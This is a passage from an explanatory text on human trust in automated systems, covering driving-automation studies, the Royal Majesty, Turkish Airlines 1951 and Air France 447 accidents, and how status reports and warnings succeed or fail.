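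People are often right to rate a robot lower after an error. After *n* events with *e* errors, an ideal observer who began by treating every possible success rate as equally likely would estimate the robot's chance of handling the next event correctly as (*n* − *e* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten events, that is 92% for a robot with no errors and 83% for a robot with one. After 50 events, the estimates are 98% and 96%, so the gap closes slowly. If an explanation had removed the gap without giving any reason to think the fault was gone, it would have made people's trust less accurate.

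The study leaves open whether transparency helps people supervise a robot. Participants could only watch and rate the robot, so they could not use its explanations to stop a wrong action. Even the less transparent robot explained a good deal, and neither version warned people when it was more likely than usual to be wrong. The result suggests that explanations can improve a robot's reputation only to a limited extent, but an operator with a stop button might still find them useful if they revealed the robot's misunderstanding before it acted.

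## Announced limits and sudden malfunctions in automated driving

In conditional automation, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in clear weather. The driver can take over at any time and may do something else while the car drives, but must be ready to resume control. When the car nears a limit that its designers foresaw, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a takeover request, a warning that the driver must resume control. A malfunction is a sudden error in conditions that the car should be able to handle, such as when glare disrupts a sensor.

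Driving allows an unusually close comparison of announced limits and unexpected faults, because a driver can encounter both on one trip, in the same car and with the same duties. But the two differ in more than the warning. A takeover request gives the driver information and a task, while a car that malfunctions may stop safely without help or may leave the driver no time to react.

### Takeover requests and malfunctions on the same drive

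Two simulator experiments published online in 2019 measured trust around takeover requests and malfunctions. In the first, 31 people rode along a 23-mile motorway in a car that could overtake by itself, and played Tetris on a tablet while it drove. The researchers paused the simulation after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres to measure trust on a 7-point scale. All the drivers received a takeover request after the second manoeuvre. Around the fourth, the car malfunctioned for 16 drivers and worked normally for the other 15. A second takeover request came near the end.

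The second experiment had 47 participants in four groups and no takeover requests. It varied whether a malfunction occurred and how much the drivers knew about malfunctions beforehand. The table shows average trust around each event.

| Event | Before | Just after | One manoeuvre later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| First takeover request (31 drivers) | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction (16 drivers) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
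| Same point, no malfunction (15 drivers) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Malfunction, little information (11 drivers) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explained beforehand (12 drivers) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The first takeover request lowered trust by about a quarter of a point, and the malfunction lowered it by more than half a point, but trust recovered quickly from both. The fall and recovery accounted for 16% of the relevant variance (partial eta squared = 0.16) for the takeover request and 51% for the malfunction. The malfunction also affected trust in the second experiment, where the fall and recovery accounted for 36% of the relevant variance among drivers with little information. By the last manoeuvre before the second takeover request, drivers who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as those who had not (5.99 against 5.72,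 *d* = 0.28, not significant).

Trust fell about half as much after the announced limit as after the malfunction, but the experiment does not allow a fair comparison of the two. The takeover request always came first, when the drivers knew the car less well. The questionnaire after the malfunction was also longer than most of the others, which the researchers suggest may have made people more critical. Trust fell by 0.11 at the same point even among drivers whose car had worked normally.

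The second takeover request reduced trust more than the first. Trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 among drivers who had seen no malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.80 among those who had. After another stretch of automated driving, it had fallen further, to 5.02 and 5.50. That last measurement also used the longer questionnaire, and trust might have recovered with more time. Still, drivers may lose trust in a car that repeatedly announces its limits.

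When the malfunction occurred, the car gave a visual and an audible signal, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, a sequence the researchers called safe mode. The drivers had no advance warning, but they knew at once that something was wrong. The experiment therefore compared a foreseen limit with an unforeseen fault that the car reported and handled safely. An undetected fault that sent the car towards another vehicle might have had a very different effect.

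Whether such a quick recovery is appropriate depends on what the drivers were judging. If they were judging the chance that the car would get through the next manoeuvre without a fault, an ideal observer using the earlier rule for the ground robot would put that chance at 80% after three successes, 67% after the fault and 71% after one more success. By then, the drivers' trust was back at its earlier level. But if they were judging whether the car would keep them safe, a controlled stop was partly good news, and they had less reason to lower their trust.

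### Explaining malfunctions beforehand

In the second experiment, the researchers told half the drivers that the car might malfunction because large white reflecting surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could give its sensors ambiguous information. The researchers also described the safe mode to these drivers in detail and let them experience it in a practice drive. The other drivers learned only that the car had a safe mode.

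When the malfunction came, trust fell by 0.08 among the drivers who had the explanation, which was not significant, and by a significant 0.47 among those who did not. The explanation did not significantly lower trust at the start (5.19 with it, 5.33 without). The groups were small, and the researchers tested the drop in each group separately instead of testing whether the two drops differed, so the result is promising but weaker than the difference in significance suggests.

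The explanation may have mattered more than the practice. In the first experiment, every driver had experienced a malfunction and a safe stop during practice without learning the cause, and trust still fell when the system malfunctioned again. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including the game the drivers played and a beep they had to respond to every minute.

Trust that changes little after a fault can be well calibrated. Suppose two drivers both expect the car to complete 95% of manoeuvres without a fault, but one driver's estimate rests on the equivalent of 20 past manoeuvres and the other's on 200. A single fault should lower the first estimate to about 90%, but the second only to 94.5%. Drivers who already know that faults occur and what happens afterwards learn less from seeing one.

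But trust would have been just as steady if the explanation had only reassured drivers. If the drivers without it were overtrusting the car, better calibration should have made the informed drivers trust it less before anything went wrong, but they did not. The explanation also let drivers judge when a fault was more likely. A driver who used it would trust the car less beside a large white truck than beside a small dark car, but the researchers did not compare trust in those situations or measure whether drivers watched the road more closely. The experiment therefore shows that trust was steadier, but not whether its resolution improved.

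### Warnings that turn out wrong or incomplete

Another experiment tested accurate and inaccurate descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver steers. The researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a realistic description that covered all the potential failures, another read an idealised description that mentioned none, and the third read an incorrect description that mentioned limits the system didn't have.

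*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on automation in cars, found that an idealised description of the system raised drivers' trust and acceptance only at first. Both declined steadily when drivers ran into unexpected limits. Drivers who began with an incomplete or incorrect understanding of the system gradually corrected it through experience, but the more mental effort this took, the less they trusted and accepted the system.

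The steady decline in trust contrasts with the quick recovery after the malfunction in the motorway experiments. A likely reason is that the motorway drivers experienced one fault followed by normal driving, whereas a cruise control system's limit recurs whenever the same conditions do. Each recurrence can remind the driver that the description was misleading.

A false warning is harder to correct than a missing one. A driver who was never told that the system can fail on bends learns this from a single failure, but a driver who was wrongly told so can't disprove it with any number of successes. Even if the system failed on 10% of bends, a driver would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a failure. Drivers who are warned about a limit that never appears may therefore remain cautious for a long time or, if they stop believing the warning, ignore others that are true.

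Many drivers do not know about important limits even in cars they own. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, studied early adopters, only two participants understood that their car's adaptive cruise control did not detect stopped vehicles. Participants' trust grew with experience, but they did not seem to become more complacent, and only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts in critical events.

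Understanding how the system works may matter more in an emergency than trusting it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' understanding of the system influenced how they reacted when it failed, while their trust in it had no effect. With only 26 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. Even so, a briefing could make takeovers safer without changing trust ratings, so steady ratings may not show whether it improved safety.

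### "High chance of success" or "low chance of failure"

A carmaker can state the same reliability as a chance of success or a chance of failure. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, tested whether the wording affects trust. They divided 30 people into three groups, whose simulated cars gave correct information 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Each person made 16 short trips through fog to a junction. Before each trip, a message described the chance of success or the chance of failure in phrases such as "relatively high" and "relatively low" instead of numbers. At the junction, the car reported whether it had detected an obstacle and suggested braking or going straight on. The participant had seven seconds to choose.

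The wording had no significant effect on trust, which averaged 3.47 out of 5 with the positive version and 3.56 with the negative one. It also had no significant effect on response times, how often people followed the car's suggestion, or how often they chose correctly. Some participants said they had not noticed a difference between the messages.

Actual reliability had a large effect. Trust averaged 4.05 with the perfect car, 3.40 with the 75% car and 3.09 with the 50% car. People also responded faster when the car was more reliable, taking about 1.0 second with the perfect car, 1.3 with the 75% car and 1.6 with the 50% car. But they rated their own awareness of the situation lowest with the perfect car, and one participant said she had virtually stopped watching the road by the last few trips.

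This design made it hard for the wording to show an effect. Participants could see whether a pedestrian was at the junction, and they chose correctly 98% of the time. They followed the suggestions of the 75% car on 76% of trips and those of the 50% car on 52%, roughly as they would have if they had ignored the suggestions and relied on what they saw. They also rated their trust only after seeing how the trip ended. A description of reliability might matter more to a driver who has to decide whether to look at the road at all.

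No group received the same car without a message, so the experiment does not show whether stating the reliability helped. People may have trusted the better cars more because of the messages, the cars' performance, or both.

### Showing the limits of cruise control

A briefing takes place before the drive, and a takeover request comes only when the driver needs to intervene. Between the two, a continuous display can show the driver how close the car is to its limits. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, tested such a display with 24 drivers, half of whom drove without it.

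The display was a yellow shape on a small screen near the driver's line of sight. It moved down as the car got closer to the vehicle ahead, grew taller as the time to collision fell, and grew wider as the difference in speed increased. It formed a triangle, like a yield sign, when the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when that vehicle was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the hardest the cruise control could brake, which was 0.28 g, or about a third of the car's full braking power.

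Seppelt and Lee used two kinds of cruise control failure. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead braked harder than the cruise control could match. In rain, the sensors stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for up to about five seconds, and the car sped up as though the road were clear. The yellow shape on the display faded to grey as the rain grew heavier and froze whenever the sensors failed.

In traffic, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently when the cruise control reached its limit. They had no collisions, compared with five among the drivers without it. The significance test for that difference (*p* = .025) treats the five collisions as independent, although one driver could have had more than one. Drivers with the display were also more likely to take over early in traffic, before the most severe braking, and made eight of the ten takeovers that Seppelt and Lee classed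 as proactive in that condition. But across all conditions, the proportion of safe takeovers did not differ significantly between the groups.

The display helped when it showed a dangerous situation on the road, but it had no measurable benefit in rain, when it had to show that the car's own sensors had failed. Drivers in both groups tended to switch the cruise control off in rain, so they experienced few sensor failures and braked in response to only 46. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading colour made the freezing harder to notice.

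Even in traffic, part of the benefit may have come from showing the distance and closing speed, which would help anyone following another vehicle. Drivers with the display did keep more consistent distances when driving manually. Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but their study had no group that received warnings instead.

The display did not seem to overload the drivers. They answered spoken questions about restaurants in 2.9 seconds with it and 4.1 without it in rain, and in 3.2 and 4.5 seconds in traffic, although the difference in traffic fell just short of statistical significance. Seppelt and Lee recorded how much drivers relied on the cruise control but did not ask how much they trusted it. In both groups, reliance fell as the failures got worse and was slow to return as they became milder. Each 20-minute drive included up to 44 failures,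 far more than a driver would normally meet.

### Showing how uncertain the car is

Other researchers have shown drivers the car's uncertainty directly. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, displayed a simple drawing of an uncertain face when the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it had more time left before a collision when the automation failed, and they trusted the automation more. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars, like the signal strength on a phone, in changing weather. Compared with drivers without the bars, those who had them spent longer looking away from the road but took over faster, and they trusted the automation less.

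Trust rose in one of these experiments and fell in the other, while takeovers improved in both. This can happen because a display can reassure drivers in good conditions and caution them in bad ones. Its effect on average trust therefore depends on how much time drivers spend in each and how much they trusted the car to begin with.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, measured how trust changed with conditions. Thirty-four participants rode in a simulated car on a motorway for 20 minutes while solving visual puzzles on a tablet. Fog reduced visibility to one of four levels. Half the participants saw an animated heartbeat whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, in thick fog, the car encountered a stopped vehicle and issued a takeover request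 seven seconds before it would have collided. Both groups received that request, so the comparison shows the effect of adding continuous feedback to a warning.

Drivers with the heartbeat display made safer takeovers. At the closest point, they were 2.8 seconds from a collision on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it (*d* = 0.77). They also swerved less sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 1.6 m/s² compared with 2.5 m/s² (*d* = 0.96). They took 2.1 seconds to touch the controls, which was not significantly faster than the other group's 2.4 seconds. The display seems to have helped mainly because these drivers already knew more about the traffic around them. When the researchers paused the simulation earlier to ask about that traffic, drivers with the display answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% for the others.

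Trust followed visibility only among the drivers who had the display. In the researchers' statistical model, their trust rose by about 16 percentage points with each step towards clearer air, compared with less than one point for the other drivers. This is direct evidence that trust had better resolution among drivers with the display. Everyone could see the fog, but the drivers without the display did not trust the car less because of it. They may not have realised how much fog affects the sensors, even though the researchers had told everyone that the system could fail.

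The result also differs from the drone experiment, in which people saw both bad weather and a falling reliability indicator but kept relying on the automation. The red flash may explain part of the difference, because it prompted drivers to reconsider just as conditions got worse. Kunze and colleagues did not test the heartbeat without the flash.

However, drivers with the heartbeat display rated their effort at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 for the others, and solved fewer puzzles even in clear air. They spent about 12% of their time looking at the display before the takeover request, and said they disliked having to check it for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep up that effort over long periods, particularly if the car was performing safely.

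*An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested three ways of keeping drivers aware of the road while they used a head-up display for something else. According to a 2026 summary by Seeing Machines, a company that makes driver-monitoring technology, an uncertainty display that stays in view may, on its own, reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the situation. Combining the display with interruptions seemed more promising, because drivers then stopped the other activity more often, including by choice.

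### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 sets safety requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The original version limited the systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and specifies when the car must issue one:

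- Before a planned event, such as reaching a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop in time if the driver does not respond.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
- For a failure that affects the system's operation, it must come immediately after the system detects the failure.

The demand that the driver take over must include a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must intensify and, unless the car is stationary, include a signal the driver can feel. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't take over, the car begins a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds before starting this manoeuvre, but after a severe failure it may start at once.

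These rules imply a minimum distance for planned events. At 130 km/h, a car that holds its speed travels about 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most the manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres. The system should therefore issue the demand at least 524 metres, or about 19 seconds, before the event. Unplanned events and failures have no such minimum, because the system cannot warn the driver before it detects the problem.

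The regulation thus requires the car to announce failures as well as limits, but a failure the system does not detect can still go unannounced. Manufacturers must include regular self-checks to reduce that risk. They must also deal with conditions that shorten the sensors' range, for example by slowing the car, handing back control or preventing the driver from switching the system on. The driver must be able to see whether the system is active or has failed, but the regulation does not require a graded display of uncertainty like the heartbeat. A car may therefore slow in thickening fog without showing how close it is to handing back control.

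## Accidents in which the crew did not know what the machine could still do

A crew can have the machine's state displayed in front of them and still not know what the machine can do. Official investigations describe this in detail for a cruise ship that ran aground in 1995 and two airliners that crashed in 2009. In each case, the crew could see or hear some sign of the problem well before the grounding or crash.

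### A one-second alarm on the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the grounding to a loose antenna cable. About 52 minutes after departure, the ship's satellite receiver lost its signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position and its heading and speed since then. The autopilot steered by these estimates without correcting for wind or current.

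The ship sailed on like this for about 33 and a half hours. It drifted 17 nautical miles west of its route, at an average of only half a knot, and ran onto a shoal near Nantucket at 10.25 the next evening. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The receiver did signal the change, with a one-second series of chirps like those of a wristwatch alarm. For the rest of the voyage it displayed "SOL", meaning it had no valid satellite position, and "DR", for dead reckoning. These letters were very small, on a screen about three inches high, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The estimated positions appeared in the same size and format as satellite positions. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

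This screen displayed the correct status for more than a day, but no one acted on it. The officers copied positions from it every hour, yet they all testified that they had not seen the letters. They had seen the letters on earlier voyages and knew what they meant, and the crew noticed them immediately after the grounding.

When the satellite signal had failed before, usually for a few minutes, the autopilot had sounded a loud alarm as the letters appeared, and the map on the radar screen had jumped about. The alarm did not sound on this voyage. The NTSB suggests that the officers had come to rely on it, although it was meant as a backup, and had stopped looking for the letters.

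### Checks that shared the same error

The autopilot's alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning, and sounded if they differed by more than 200 metres. This worked when a poor satellite signal made the receiver's position jump. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same compass and speed log, so the two calculated positions matched while the ship drifted away from them.

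The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not read the mark. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had assumed that connected equipment would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had expected a receiver without satellite data to send blanks, stop sending or repeat the same position.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took it from the same receiver, so the plots were not an independent check. The ship had a second navigation system, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. Near Bermuda, the navigator expected the two systems to differ by up to a mile. At its average rate of drift, the ship was a mile off course within about two hours, and by evening the error was far larger than the 500 metres he would have expected near the US coast.

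The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the satellite receiver failed, but unless he compared the two, he had little chance of discovering that it had failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared them at 5 and 6 that afternoon and found a difference of about a mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's position, which was probably more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

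Other checks failed for more ordinary reasons. The crew had left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar at about the time and place he expected the entrance buoy for the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck well to the west. He did not confirm it by eye because the displays showed the ship on course.

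The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the satellite receiver showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported unfamiliar red lights, and later blue and white water ahead, he did nothing, trusting the display over the only evidence that could have shown him it was wrong. The NTSB adds that the receiver had worked well for more than three years, which may have made a second source of position seem unnecessary. People in experiments similarly check reliable machines less.

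### What the pilots of Turkish Airlines 1951 could see

The officers of the Royal Majesty would have understood the message if they had noticed it. The pilots of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 noticed that an instrument was faulty but did not know what else depended on it. Their Boeing 737-800 crashed 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board.

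The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) explains how one wrong reading led to the crash. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as usable. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter's reading and would switch to the right one only if the left one registered a fault. It therefore reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown.

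The autopilot in use got its height readings from the right altimeter, which was working. It raised the nose as the speed fell to keep the aircraft on the glide path, the sloping line down to the runway. The table covers the 100 seconds from the start of the final descent to the stall warning, which shakes the pilots' control columns.

| Seconds since leaving 2,000 feet | What the pilots could see or feel |
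|---|---|
| 2 | "RETARD" appears on both pilots' main displays |
| 60 | Engine power stays at idle after the flaps extend fully, when it should normally rise |
| 75 | Airspeed falls below the selected 144 knots |
| 85 | The nose rises unusually high for an approach |
| 90 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes |
| 100 | The control columns shake |

After several unexplained warnings about the landing gear, the captain said "radio altimeter". A third pilot, observing the flight, later remarked that the radio altimeter had failed, and the captain agreed. But the first officer was flying with the right autopilot, and his display showed the correct height. Neither the manuals nor the training explained that the autothrottle still depended on the left altimeter, so the pilots had reason to think the fault did not matter.

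The crew also had no procedure to follow. Boeing told the investigators that a checklist has to start from a readily identifiable failure, with an alert or fault warning, and this failure had neither. A fault that triggers no warning can therefore also leave the crew without instructions.

The display read "RETARD" almost to the end, which accurately described what the autothrottle was doing. But air traffic control had lined the aircraft up to reach the glide path from above. The pilots needed to descend and slow down, so they expected the engines to be at idle. For about 75 seconds, the aircraft's speed and descent were consistent with what they had asked for. After that, they needed to notice that the power had not come back on while they were busy with the landing checklist.

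The display was only one of several causes. The airline's rules required the captain to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because the aircraft was not yet ready to land. The pilots also failed to monitor their airspeed, although all pilots are trained to do so during an approach.

When the columns began to shake in warning, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took over the controls, and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds after the warning began, one of the pilots pushed them fully forward. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

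### The same fault on earlier flights

Recorded data from this aircraft contained 148 wrong radio altimeter readings in 1,143 flights over ten months. Maintenance records for a somewhat longer period list only 16 altimeter faults. Pilots could not have seen every wrong reading, because the display shows no radio height above 2,500 feet, but they also did not report some serious cases. On each of the two days before the crash, the autothrottle had gone into the same mode too early. The crews switched it off and landed safely. They did not write up the problem, because it had not recurred on the return flight or could not be reproduced on the ground.

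Intermittent failures make it especially hard for a crew to know what the machine can still do. The fault disappears before anyone can examine it, and the next crew receives a record that shows no fault.

Boeing had reviewed two similar cases in 2004 and concluded that pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have told airlines about the problem then. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* relays a New York Times report that unpublished expert studies were more critical of Boeing's design choices than the official report was.

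Boeing estimated that in 2008, altimeters on this family of aircraft gave a wrong height without a failure warning 456 times, about 18% of all altimeter faults. In the other 2,075 cases, there was a warning or the altimeter did not work at all.

After the crash, the investigators learned of four more flights on which the autothrottle had cut power too early, all of which landed safely. Counting the two earlier flights of the same aircraft, six crews coped with the fault and one did not. Crews who land safely may never report the fault, so we cannot conclude that crews cope six times out of seven. Investigators likewise had no reason to study voyages on which an officer noticed "DR" and fixed the antenna, so we can learn from these accidents how a misunderstanding leads to disaster, but not how often it does.

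The four later flights support one part of the explanation. All four were already on the glide path in a stable approach, where idle engines would have been out of place. The Amsterdam crew had the same message on their displays when idle engines looked right.

### Air France 447 and the stall warning

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. According to the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the measured speeds temporarily disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The two copilots did not control the flight path, and the aircraft stalled. When the captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was already in the stall that lasted until it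 hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28. All 228 people on board died.

An Airbus A330 normally flies in "normal law", in which the computers prevent the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. The loss of reliable airspeed had also switched the flight controls to "alternate law", which lacked that protection, though the pilots still had a stall warning.

Messages on the central display showed that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off, and that the flight controls were in alternate law with protections lost. These messages accurately described the consequences of the failure, but none of the early ones gave its cause, which was that the measured airspeeds disagreed. A pilot also had to remember that "protections lost" meant pulling back on the stick could now stall the aircraft. The BEA lists as one of the causes that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure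 for it.

The stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, an article on the aviation news site AVweb. It stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, as the nose stayed high and the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots. The warning relied on sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the aircraft, and the computers rejected their readings as invalid below that speed. When the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the warning started again.

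The rule makes some sense, since such sensors are unreliable in very slow air. But silence could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers had no valid measurement. The operator of the inspection machine faces the same ambiguity if the bulb in the amber lamp burns out. The ambiguity was more dangerous in the aircraft because lowering the nose to recover could raise the measured speed and bring the warning back. A pilot who took silence as a sign of success would have learned not to lower the nose.

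We can't be sure that this happened to the crew of flight 447. The stall warning had already sounded for 54 seconds without the crew recovering, so its later silence cannot explain why they failed to respond at first. They had just lost their airspeed readings and may have doubted the warning too, though that is speculation. The aviation magazine Flying notes that the investigators recommended a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

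### Feedback and mode awareness

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman had described a similar problem in 1990, in *The "Problem" with Automation*. He argued that too little feedback from automation was more to blame than too much automation. In a thought experiment, a captain hands control either to an autopilot or to a first officer, and a fault slowly starts to pull the aircraft off course. The autopilot compensates silently until it can do no more, whereas a first officer would probably mention quite early that the controls needed more and more correction.

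Flight 1951 fits this description closely. The autopilot kept the plane on the glide path by raising the nose further and further, and staying on the path hid the loss of speed. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the change and might have remarked on it. Norman wanted automation to give this kind of running commentary during normal work, so that operators would not first learn of a problem from an alarm.

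The other two accidents fit less well. The satellite receiver on the Royal Majesty gave feedback, but in a place and form that made it easy to miss. The crew of flight 447 got a great deal of feedback all at once and struggled to work out what it meant, so more feedback would not necessarily have helped them.

In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), Nadine Sarter and David Woods used "mode awareness" for a supervisor's ability to track what an automated system is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Someone can know the name of the current mode and still lack this awareness. For example, a pilot who read "RETARD" correctly also needed to know that the engines would stay at idle when the speed reached 144 knots.

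With simple machines, a mode error usually means that the operator gives a command suited to a mode other than the one selected. The NTSB mentions an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992 after its pilots, intending a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. Sarter and Woods noted that more advanced automation can also change modes without a direct command, for instance in response to a sensor. This happened in all three accidents here. Nobody on the Royal Majesty chose dead reckoning, and neither airline crew chose the mode involved in its accident.

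Research on where pilots look suggests that mode messages are a weak safeguard against such changes. The Dutch Safety Board cites several studies, some by Sarter, which found that pilots do not actively look at these messages and that display design does little to help them.

### Four requirements for a usable status report

These failures suggest four requirements for a usable status report:

1. The operator notices it.
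2. It lasts as long as the condition.
3. The operator can tell from it what the machine has lost.
4. The operator can tell from it what to do now.

The table applies them to the main signals in each accident.

| | Royal Majesty: "SOL" and "DR" | Turkish Airlines 1951: "RETARD" | Air France 447: messages and stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Noticed** | No | Apparently not | The loss of airspeed was, but the crew did not identify the stall |
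| **Lasted** | The letters did, but the sound lasted one second | Almost to the end | The stall warning did not |
| **Showed what was lost** | Yes, to someone who knew the abbreviations | No | Partly, but the early messages did not give the cause |
| **Showed what to do** | No | No | The early messages did not lead the crew to the right procedure |

On the Royal Majesty, meeting the first requirement might have been enough. The NTSB concluded that a connected external alarm, or one that the crew had to silence, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. The officers knew the abbreviations and had another navigation system.

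Noticing "RETARD" would have helped the pilots of flight 1951 less. It correctly named the autothrottle's mode, but that mode was also compatible with the descent they wanted, so the word did not show that anything was wrong. They needed to know that the autothrottle was using a false height and would not maintain their speed.

The second requirement is hard to meet with sound alone. An alarm that sounded for 33 hours would be unbearable, and officers would find a way to disconnect it. If they can silence it, the sound no longer lasts as long as the fault. One solution is to pair a sound that continues until someone acknowledges it with a visible sign that remains until the fault is gone. The sign should appear where people use the affected information. On the Royal Majesty, it could have been a change in how the ship's position appeared on the radar map, which the officers trusted and looked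 at throughout the voyage.

Meeting the fourth requirement can do harm when the diagnosis is wrong, as wrong recommendations did in the icing experiments. An instruction is safest when it suits every likely cause. A prompt to check the airspeed and add power would have helped the pilots of flight 1951 even if no one had diagnosed the altimeter fault. The Dutch Safety Board recommended that Boeing and the regulators assess an audible low-speed warning, which would also work without a diagnosis because it responds to low speed whatever the cause.

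Even a report that meets all four requirements can fail if the operator does not believe it or is too overloaded to take it in. The stall warning on flight 447 was loud, identified the danger and sounded for almost a minute before it first cut out during the stall. Pilots train to respond to that warning, yet the crew did not recover the aircraft.

All four requirements also depend on the machine detecting its own fault. The left altimeter on flight 1951 did not, but the right one gave the aircraft a correct height, just as Loran-C gave the Royal Majesty a correct position. Comparing the two sources would have exposed the error in either case, though it would also have produced some false alarms. Newer autothrottle software for the Boeing 737 compares the altimeters and cuts power for landing only if they agree to within 20 feet. Older aircraft like the one that crashed could not use that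 software, and in tests it did not always prevent the engines from going to idle too early.

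## When the status report is itself wrong

A status report can give a false alarm, which is a warning while the machine is working normally, or a miss, which is silence while the machine is degraded. The faulty altimeter on flight 1951 produced a miss when it marked its reading as usable. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A lamp that lights at the first trace of fog on the lens, rather than only in thick fog, will miss fewer foggy periods but will more often light for no good reason.

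### What the two errors cost

In the earlier cost example, a machine is degraded in 20 of every 100 cases, a check costs 1 unit and a missed error costs 10. The total cost is 28 with a perfect report and 68 with none. Suppose the report catches only 60% of degraded cases and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones.

| | Cases | Machine's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, degraded | 12 | 3.6 |
| Flagged, normal | 8 | 0.08 |
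| Unflagged, degraded | 8 | 2.4 |
| Unflagged, normal | 72 | 0.72 |

An operator who checks the 20 flagged cases loses 20 units to checks and 31.2 to the 3.12 remaining errors, a total of 51.2. The flawed report therefore saves 16.8 units, compared with 40 for a perfect one.

The remaining errors are spread over 80 unflagged cases, a hidden error rate of 3.9%. With a perfect report, that rate would be 1%, so an operator who assumes that the machine is working normally in unflagged cases underestimates the risk by a factor of almost four. At these stakes the mistake is harmless, because checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 10%. But if a missed error cost more than about 26 units (100 with a perfect report), the operator should check the unflagged cases too, and the report would no longer save anything.

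Each degraded case that goes unflagged adds 2 units of loss, because the operator skips a 1-unit check but loses an average of 3 units. Each false alarm adds 0.9 units, because the operator makes a check that prevents almost nothing. Eight of each account for the 23.2-unit difference between 28 and 51.2. One miss here does about as much harm as two false alarms, provided that the operator keeps acting on the warnings.

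### Compliance and reliance on silence

Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, and reliance is not acting while there is no warning. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM*, a talk on air transport by drone and similar aircraft, Yamani (2025) gives the example of a smoke detector. People comply when they leave the building because the alarm is sounding, and they rely on the detector when they stay inside because it is quiet. This sense of reliance is narrower than leaving a task to a machine, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for it.

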